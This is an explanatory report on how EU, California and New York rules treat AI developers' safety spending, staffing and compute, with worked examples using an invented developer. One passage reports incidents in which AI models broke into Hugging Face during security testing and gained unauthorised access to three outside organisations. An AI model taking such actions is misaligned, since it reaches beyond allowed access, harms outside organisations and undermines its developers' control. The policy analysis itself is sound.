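# Requirements and proposals for disclosing AI developers' safety investment

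## What safety investment is and what disclosing it can mean

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) devotes to managing the risks of its models and to safety research. Disclosure mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, of which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. People outside these companies rarely see how they divide resources between making models more capable, serving customers and keeping the models safe. Some laws and codes of practice now affect safety investment or its disclosure, and researchers, investors and at least one developer have proposed that companies publish figures. These rules and proposals differ in what they cover. Spending enough on safety and publishing the amount spent are separate commitments, and a company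 can meet either without the other.

### What the money buys

Compute, the computing power used to train, study or run AI models, is among a frontier developer's largest costs. Companies usually measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip most models run on. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025.

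Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at individual companies sorts costs into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and a remainder. Its Anthropic figures come from press reports, which imply total expenses of about $9.7 billion for 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models. Epoch AI could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. The remainder would cover outside services, which in safety work include testers who attack a model before its release, security contractors and auditors.

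None of those headings separates out safety, and more detailed ones may not either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track their compute across pre-training (the long first training run on a very large dataset), later training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models, and customer use. These headings follow the stages of building and running a model, and safety work happens at several of them. A single later training run can teach a model both to write better code and to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A company that wants a safety figure therefore has to sort its work by purpose, which takes judgement.

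### Which activities might count as safety

Almost any list of safety work would include alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Research* page lists an alignment team alongside an interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, and a Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to learn the full extent of their capabilities. The page also lists economics and societal impacts teams, which study how AI affects people and firms. A narrow definition of safety would exclude these two teams.

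Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do things like help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Misuse monitoring looks for the same dangers in customers' requests once the model is on sale, often with classifiers, which are models that flag suspicious exchanges. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Compliance is the legal and administrative work of meeting the rules, such as writing reports, keeping records and answering regulators. A company would need some security and compliance staff even if its models posed no unusual risk, so the case for counting their whole cost as safety investment is weaker. Researchers also disagree about exactly what most of the other items should include.

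The share of compute counted as safety can double depending on whether it includes classifiers that check for misuse. In a hypothetical compute budget from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), 64 percent goes to research that makes models more capable, 21 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to misuse classifiers, and 4 percent to research with minimal effect on capabilities. The remaining 7 percent sits idle. Safety's share is 4 percent if only the research with minimal effect on capabilities counts, and 8 percent if the classifiers count too.

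Dean and Larsen count any project with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. A study that made a model both more honest and more useful would be excluded from the safety figure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also count doubtful cases as capabilities work. Their definition is meant to support a limit on capabilities research, so they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work avoid the limit under another name. A definition built for that purpose will tend to understate safety investment. The work it leaves outside capabilities is also a mixture, because it includes some narrow product development as well as narrow safety work.

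### Units and totals

A company can state its safety investment in money, people or compute. The amount means little to a reader who does not know the size of the company. The safety share gives that context by dividing safety investment by a stated total, such as all compute, research compute, research spending or staff.

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research of all kinds, including 4 for safety. It employs 5,000 people, 400 of them in safety. It spends $12 billion a year on research, including $0.9 billion on safety.

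| Safety investment | Stated total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units of compute | 100 units (all compute) | 4% |
| 4 units of compute | 60 units (research compute) | 6.7% |
| 400 people | 5,000 people (all staff) | 8% |
| $0.9 billion | $12 billion (research spending) | 7.5% |

All four shares are correct, and the highest is twice the lowest. The company could truthfully publish any of them.

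Suppose that $9 billion of the research budget pays for the 60 units of research compute, at $150 million a unit, and the other $3 billion pays 4,000 research staff an average of $750,000 each. Safety's 4 units of compute then cost $0.6 billion and its 400 people cost $0.3 billion, which add up to the $0.9 billion. Because the money figure already covers compute and staff, adding it to the compute and staff figures would count the same resources twice. For the same reason, safety's share of the money, 7.5 percent, must fall between its 6.7 percent share of research compute and its 10 percent share of research staff.

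That 10 percent is higher than the 8 percent in the table only because it is a share of the 4,000 employees who do research, not of all 5,000. Chan and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of total, counting researchers team by team and leaving out people who build products on top of existing models, along with business, marketing and legal staff. Applied consistently, the rule would also remove compliance lawyers from the safety count.

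A developer's total compute can change for reasons unrelated to safety, and this can change the share that goes to safety. If the invented developer doubled its compute to 200 units and gave all the new capacity to customers, the safety share of all compute would fall from 4 to 2 percent, although safety work would still use 4 units. Safety's share of research compute would stay at 6.7 percent. If the company instead tripled its original compute and kept the same proportions, safety compute would rise from 4 units to 12 but every share would stay the same, so disclosing only shares would hide the growth.

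Anthropic has described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute spent on safety does not measure the whole safety effort. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic attached this caveat to its own figures. One of those figures is an estimate that safety took about 6 percent of the company's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

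Staff counts include work that uses very little compute, such as drafting a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. But they depend on how the company counts an engineer who spends two days a week on safety. An advantage of measuring spending is that companies already track R&D spending for their budgets and taxes, as Chan and colleagues point out. They add that standardized tax definitions could help outsiders compare companies. Those definitions give a usable total for research spending, but they don't separate safety research from other research.

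### Four obligations that are easy to confuse

A *resource adequacy duty* requires a developer to give risk management enough resources, but not necessarily to report how much it gives. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains such a duty. The invented developer would have to judge, and perhaps defend to a regulator, whether 400 people and 4 units of compute are enough for the risks its models pose. The answer could change if the models changed, even with the same staff and compute.

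*Practice disclosure* is a duty to describe how the company manages risks, without reporting amounts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Chan and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Anthropic notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. A developer can describe its tests and approval procedures in detail without giving any figure for spending, staff or compute.

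*Amount disclosure* is a duty or a request to report how much money, staff or compute goes to safety. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the most developed example, a proposal called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI R&D, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. A pure reporting duty does not set how much a company must devote to safety, so a company that truthfully reported no safety compute would comply.

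A *minimum share* is a rule or pledge that safety will receive at least a stated fraction of resources. A law might require that at least 5 percent of compute go to safety. The invented developer would comply if the requirement applied to research compute, where its safety share is 6.7 percent, but not if it applied to all compute, where its share is 4 percent. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work as one possibility when it released its compute figures.

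People sometimes discuss minimum shares together with ceilings on capabilities research, but a ceiling doesn't necessarily direct more resources to safety. Lifland gives the example of a 10 percent cap on AI R&D compute. A company could meet such a cap by using the freed compute to serve customers, leaving its safety researchers with no more than before.

A single law could impose several of these obligations. A minimum share depends on amount disclosure, because nobody can enforce it unless the company reports amounts to someone, even if only to a regulator. A resource adequacy duty does not necessarily require disclosing amounts, because a regulator might ask for the figures or might judge adequacy from the quality of a company's risk assessments.

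### Who might receive the figures, and why they want them

A company can disclose its safety investment by publishing the figures, sending them to a regulator in confidence, giving them to investors in a filing or on request, or opening its records to an auditor who then vouches for the totals. Lifland considers the auditor's check the necessary part of VCAD and publication a desirable addition. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some measures, including the distribution of compute, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

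The recipients want the figures for different purposes. A regulator that enforces a resource adequacy duty needs some basis for judging whether a developer has met it. Investors may want to know how exposed a company is to accidents and lawsuits, and whether its spending matches its promises. An auditor needs the underlying records to test a claim that others will rely on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the wider public follow AI development while the world considers slowing it.

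Outsiders currently depend largely on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes public information about the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Information about compute and staffing inside the companies also comes mostly from voluntary releases.

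Some people have tried to estimate the safety share from outside the companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the titles and dates of research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A Gemini language model estimates the probability that each title concerns safety, and a statistical model then traces how the proportion of safety titles changes over time at each company. Publications may be a poor guide to resources, because a company that published its safety papers and kept its capabilities research secret would have a high proportion of safety titles however little it spent on safety. The comparison between companies is also shaky, because Google DeepMind's titles come from an index of papers, while a post on the front page of a company's website reflects a choice about what to show the public.

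## The European duty to give risk management adequate resources

European regulators can ask companies about their safety investment, so they don't have to estimate it from lists of published papers. The companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have also promised to give risk management appropriate resources, though they haven't promised to report the amount.

### Where the duty comes from

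The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Officials presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission is reviewing that threshold.

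Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not mention budgets, staff or compute, so a company that did all four things well with a small team would comply.

The duty to provide adequate resources comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted over nine months. The Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while those that do not must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states in its objectives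 that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code. Article 55 still applies to Meta, but it is less clear whether the Code's promise about resources does. Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If so, a company that had not signed might still have to show that its risk managers have adequate resources.

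### Who manages the risk and what they must receive

In Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing that risk, give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility into four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's risk management. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks for the board that the arrangements are adequate. A company that sets up all four roles in this way, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to meet the measure.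 Smaller companies can use a simpler structure.

Measure 8.2 requires a signatory to ensure that its management bodies, meaning its board and senior executives, oversee the allocation of resources to these people. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks from the signatory's models and must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and compute. Under the chapter's glossary, lists of this kind are minimums, so a company that hired generously would still have to provide compute.

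The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or newer methods that go further. The definition does not mention the company's revenue or its spending on capabilities research, so the safety share does not determine whether a company complies. The hypothetical developer in the previous section uses 60 units of compute for research, 4 of them for safety. If it tripled the other 56, safety's share of research compute would fall from 6.7 percent to 2.3 percent. The company would still comply if 4 units were enough to address the risks of the resulting models, but they might well not be, since more capable models usually need more testing and stronger safeguards.

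The duty also covers only part of a company's safety investment, because it concerns people who manage systemic risks from the company's own models. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A team that tests whether models can assist work on pathogens is clearly covered. A team studying how to align systems that nobody has built yet might not be, and an economics team probably isn't.

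In Commitment 9, on serious incidents, signatories separately promise to resource the tracking, documenting and reporting of incidents at a level appropriate for the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement. This test is narrower, and officials can apply it to a particular event. If a model contributed to a power grid shutdown and the company had one part-time employee investigating, the shortfall would be fairly easy to show.

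An appendix on model evaluations is more specific. It requires evaluation teams to have adequate staff and engineering support, and enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. They must also have enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The chapter gives no comparable figure for staff, money or compute.

### What companies do not have to report

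Signatories produce several kinds of document under the safety chapter, but they do not have to state in any of them how much money, how many staff or how much computing power they devote to safety.

| Document | Who receives it | Nearest item to a resource figure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Measures 1.1 to 1.4) | AI Office | How the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk |
| Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) | AI Office | A description of the resources given to evaluation teams |
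| Serious incident report (Measure 9.2) | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A root cause analysis, which might reveal thin staffing |
| Internal records (Measure 10.1) | AI Office, on request | "Key decisions" in assessing and mitigating systemic risk |
| Public summaries (Measure 10.2) | The public, where necessary for managing systemic risk | None |

The framework is the natural place for a resource figure because it already has to describe how the company carries out Commitment 8, though Measure 1.1 requires this only for the part about responsibility. Under Measure 1.3, a company must review its framework at least once a year and judge whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. A serious review would have to consider staffing. Measure 1.4 entitles the AI Office to the framework and its updates but does not mention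 the review.

The Model Report comes closer. Under Measure 7.3, a company must describe the "access and other resources" it gave its internal evaluation teams and independent external evaluators. The company could include amounts, such as GPU-hours and headcount, but it could probably also satisfy the item by explaining that the team had enough compute to repeat its tests. The item leaves out everyone who works on safeguards, security, monitoring or alignment. The measure also calls for a high-level description of the "techniques and assets" the company will use to develop the model over the next six months. Officials could learn something from this about the company's plans for capabilities research, but not the amounts involved.

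Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the omission, since the AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions except where national security law requires them. EU lawmakers have also been willing to require figures on resources elsewhere. The EU's law on online platforms makes the largest platforms report how many people they employ to moderate content. The AI Act's *Annex XI* makes every provider of a general-purpose model document the computational resources used to train it, for instance as a number of floating-point operations, along with training time and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must add detailed descriptions of their evaluations and, where applicable, of their adversarial testing, but they don't have to state how much compute or how many staff they used for this work.

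An official with these documents could therefore learn how much compute went into a model and read a description of how the company tested it, but could not work out what share of research compute went to safety. The safety figure would be incomplete, and so would the total, because a figure for one model's training leaves out most of the experiments and abandoned runs that make up research compute.

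### The indicators that the drafters dropped

The idea of pairing responsibility with resources is older than the Code. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to carrying out their other commitments, which included publishing safety frameworks. They also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they were doing so, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments did not specify any figure for companies to publish, and no regulator was responsible for checking whether the resources were sufficient.

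The Code's drafters at one stage planned to include indicators. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, had three levels: commitments, measures, and key performance indicators, some of them quantitative. The drafters called the indicators preliminary and expected the final version to contain more detailed ones. They suggested that a model with a given capability might trigger a given safeguard, with indicators to track whether the company had put it in place. This draft already contained a commitment on allocating responsibility for systemic risk.

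By March 2025 the same drafters had decided against including indicators. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final text. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. Their explanation does not mention safety budgets or headcounts, so it is not evidence that anyone proposed a spending figure and had it rejected. But leaving out indicators removed the level of the Code where such a figure would most naturally have gone.

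Both drafts included a principle that would count against a spending figure. Measures were to be hard for companies to circumvent, and one way to achieve this was to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". Safety headcount is such a proxy, because it measures what goes into risk management and is a poor measure of whether the work succeeds. The same principle required measures to be specific enough that companies would clearly understand how to meet them. A requirement for "appropriate" resources avoids the proxy but is not very specific.

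### How the AI Office could obtain the figures

The Commission can ask companies how much they devote to risk management, even though they don't have to volunteer the amounts. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it may request the documents a provider has drawn up, or "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider then has to answer. The AI Office could, for example, ask how many people worked on evaluations and safeguards in each of the last four quarters, and how many GPU-hours they used.

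A company might object that a headcount is not necessary for assessing compliance, because Article 55 contains no duty to employ a particular number of people. That objection would be weaker from a signatory that relies on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Such a company is also relying on Measure 8.2, and officials can hardly judge whether its allocation of resources is appropriate without knowing what it was.

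Measure 10.1 should make some of the evidence available, because it requires signatories to keep track of how they assess and reduce systemic risk, including their key decisions. They may wait to compile these records until the AI Office asks for them. A board's decision to move a large amount of compute away from safety looks like a key decision, but the company could argue that it was an ordinary budget decision, and the measure does not settle the question. If the board never discussed the change, the absence of any record would suggest that the management bodies had not overseen the allocation as Measure 8.2 requires.

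Records of decisions are still not accounts of the resources used, so a company that has never sorted its compute by purpose would have to estimate how much it used for risk management. The AI Office would need to specify what to count, such as whether to include misuse classifiers, before it could compare answers.

The AI Act sets a clearer penalty for withholding or misstating information than for doing too little safety work. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information under Article 91, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not a ground for a fine, although the Commission must take such commitments into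 account when it sets one. The Commission would first need to find an infringement of the Act itself, such as a failure to mitigate a systemic risk, which an underfunded safety team would help to explain. If a company lied about the size of its safety team, the Commission could fine it without finding any such failure.

The Commission can also examine the models directly. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, allows it to require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Officials might find weak safeguards, as one would expect if the safety team lacked staff or compute, but the evaluation would not show whether that shortage was the cause.

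### What it has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the recipients. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

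Incidents that summer gave officials reason to question AI developers. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during security testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

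In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents.

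None of these accounts mentions a question about safety staff, budgets or compute. Such questions would fit with the others, because it is hard to assess a company's answer about how it monitors its models without knowing how many people read the alerts.

### When a company halves its safety compute

Suppose the invented developer has signed the safety chapter. It cuts safety compute from 4 units to 2 and keeps its 400 safety staff, while its next model is considerably more capable than the last. Whether this breaches Measure 8.2 depends on why the company made the cut and which work lost the compute.

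The company might have found a way to run the same evaluations at half the cost. Its risk managers could then do everything they did before, and the cut would not be a breach unless the new model needed more. The company might instead have cancelled long-term alignment research that no current risk assessment depended on. People who care about safety investment might consider that the worst possible cut, but the Code's resource duty may not cover it.

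If shorter evaluations meant that the team could no longer repeat its tests, or could not give the model enough compute to show its full abilities, the company would fall short of the appendix on model evaluations as well as Measure 8.2. It could avoid the breach by delaying the release until the team had finished, because signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The resources a company needs therefore depend partly on how fast it wants to release models, so two units might be adequate for one release a year but not for four.

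A procedural breach would be the easiest to prove, because officials would not need to decide how much compute was enough. If the head of research moved the compute without the board or senior executives overseeing the change, the company would have broken Measure 8.2 whatever the effect on safety.

Few people could notice any of this. The safety staff would know, and so should the executive who monitors risk and the internal auditors. External evaluators might see that their own tests had less compute, but not how everyone else's compute had changed. The AI Office would see the new model's evaluation results and a description of the evaluators' resources in the Model Report. The growth in the model's capabilities could oblige the company to review its framework and update its Model Report, but the cut in safety compute would require neither unless it gave the company reasonable grounds to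 think that its risk management or its safety case had been materially weakened.

That leaves staff as the most likely source. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. If officials learned of that incident from a blog post, they are unlikely to notice an unannounced reallocation of compute.

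### Whether a flexible standard can be enforced

A flexible standard has advantages over a fixed amount. Frontier developers differ in how many models they run and who uses them, so a sum that is generous for one could be far too little for another. The amount that counts as appropriate also rises as models become more dangerous, without anyone amending the Code. A minimum share of, say, 5 percent would stay the same even if the company's latest model could help with a cyberattack on a hospital. A duty tied to risk also gives companies less reason to hire people just to raise a headcount.

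Nobody has established which resources count as appropriate. The glossary defines best practice by what providers of these models accept as best, but the providers don't publish comparable figures for their safety resources. A company accused of spending too little could point out that officials have no norm to judge it by. Courts and regulators apply vague standards in other fields, but they usually develop them over many cases, and the AI Office has only just started.

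The AI Office also has few people working on safety. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe, a news agency covering the EU institutions, puts the number working on AI safety at 40, out of 140 in the whole AI Office. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 in total.

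The possible fine may not deter a company much either. Halving safety compute would free 2 units for the invented developer, worth $300 million a year at $150 million a unit. If its worldwide turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The company would expect to save more than it lost in the first year unless it saw at least a 50 percent chance of the maximum fine. Commission officials would also have to discover the cut and connect it to an infringement of the Act before they could impose any fine. Losing access to the European market would be a much larger penalty, but the Commission has spoken of using it only in extreme cases.

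These problems make the duty weak at present, but the AI Office could strengthen it without a new law. The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. If the AI Office sent each of them the same Article 91 request, with the same definitions of safety staff and safety compute, it would get a first set of comparable figures. An unusually low figure would not prove a breach, but it would help a team of 36 decide which providers to examine first.

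## What California and New York require instead of spending figures

California and New York have each passed a law for frontier developers, and both laws rely on practice disclosure. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks, and the states can fine them for misleading descriptions. Neither law includes anything like the European promise to give risk managers appropriate resources, or requires a company to report its safety staff, budget or compute.

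### Which developers California covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used to train the same model further. That threshold is ten times the level at which EU officials presume systemic risk.

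Most of the duties apply only to a large frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This exempts small companies, as well as a company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue, however much it spends on training.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Much of what a company might call safety work, such as studying how chatbots affect lonely users, is unrelated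 to these risks.

### What a large developer must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
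- reviewing assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- instituting "internal governance practices" to ensure that it carries out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models

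The governance item is the part of California's law that comes closest to covering resources. A company could answer it by naming a safety committee, the executive who chairs it and the approvals that a release needs. The company could add that the committee can draw on 400 staff, but the law doesn't require that. The European code covers responsibility and resources in separate measures, and California's governance item resembles only the responsibility measure.

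SB 53's item on standards could indirectly create a duty to provide adequate resources. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to determine and provide the resources its management system needs. A developer that built this standard into its framework would take on that duty. However, SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it approaches standards, so it could choose others.

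Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

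The "extent" of outside evaluation is the only item in the transparency report that a company might naturally express as an amount, such as the number of days the evaluators had, and those details matter. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that, according to Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. A company could still satisfy the item without giving an amount, by stating which firms it used and what they examined.

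### When a cut in safety resources breaks the law

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise in that document becomes enforceable. If the invented developer from the earlier sections wrote that at least 5 percent of its research compute would go to safety, the state could enforce that minimum. Companies therefore have a reason to keep such figures out of their frameworks, since omitting them avoids the legal risk.

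Suppose the framework contains no figure and the company cuts safety compute from 4 units to 2. It doesn't have to announce the cut. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but this company has changed only its budget. It would be breaking the law if the smaller budget meant that staff skipped tests the framework promised, though a company with a vaguer framework could make the same cut lawfully.

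SB 53 gives some protection to the employees most likely to notice a problem. It bars retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with power to investigate. An evaluator who could point to missing tests would have a good case for protection, but one who knew only that the safety budget had halved would have to explain why that created a specific danger.

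### False claims about safety spending

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so a false claim in a blog post or interview could violate it.

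If the invented developer announced that it used 20 percent of its research compute to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but its records showed 6.7 percent, it would have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, even though no law required the statement. The attorney general would still have to persuade a court that the difference was material, a term the Act does not define.

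Other cases would be harder to win. Counting misuse classifiers can double the share of compute that a company reports as safety compute, and SB 53 does not define that term. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company could probably defend the higher figure if it explained what it had counted. A boast about "safety research" in general might fall outside the ban, because the research might have little to do with catastrophic risk.

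The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or comply with its framework. Each of the invented developer's 100 units of compute costs $150 million a year, so $1 million would pay for about two and a half days of one unit. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lied would break the law without facing this fine.

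### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, compute and revenue thresholds, and ban on false statements as California's law. The two states require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as identical. The ten topics match, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in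 detail" how it "handles" them. A New York official could use those words to object to a vague paragraph on governance, but they would be a weak basis for demanding a headcount.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
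| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Officials' power to add reporting items | Very limited | Broad |
| Safety staff, budget or compute | Not required | Not required |

The new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at an AI security company, joined in September as deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A week later Letitia James, the state's attorney general, announced a separate unit to bring cases under the RAISE Act. Large developers pay for the state's oversight through assessments.

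### Whether New York could add a resource figure

The RAISE Act gives DIGIT two possible ways to require a figure without new legislation. One is the disclosure statement that large developers file to register. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", including the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, which the Act lists. DIGIT could try to add figures for safety staff or safety compute.

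Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it materially changes. If safety compute were on the form, a cut from 4 units to 2 would probably oblige the hypothetical developer to file again, so officials would learn of it without a whistleblower. But the items in the Act mostly identify the company and its owners, and a developer could argue that a question about its safety budget doesn't belong with them. The specific penalty for failing to file, or for failing to correct false information, is also only $1,000 a day.

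DIGIT's general rulemaking power looks more promising for requiring a resource figure. DIGIT may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The Act gives an expressly non-exhaustive list of examples, including information after an incident and the sharing of plans and protocols. A resource figure would fit the legislature's stated view that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the risks.

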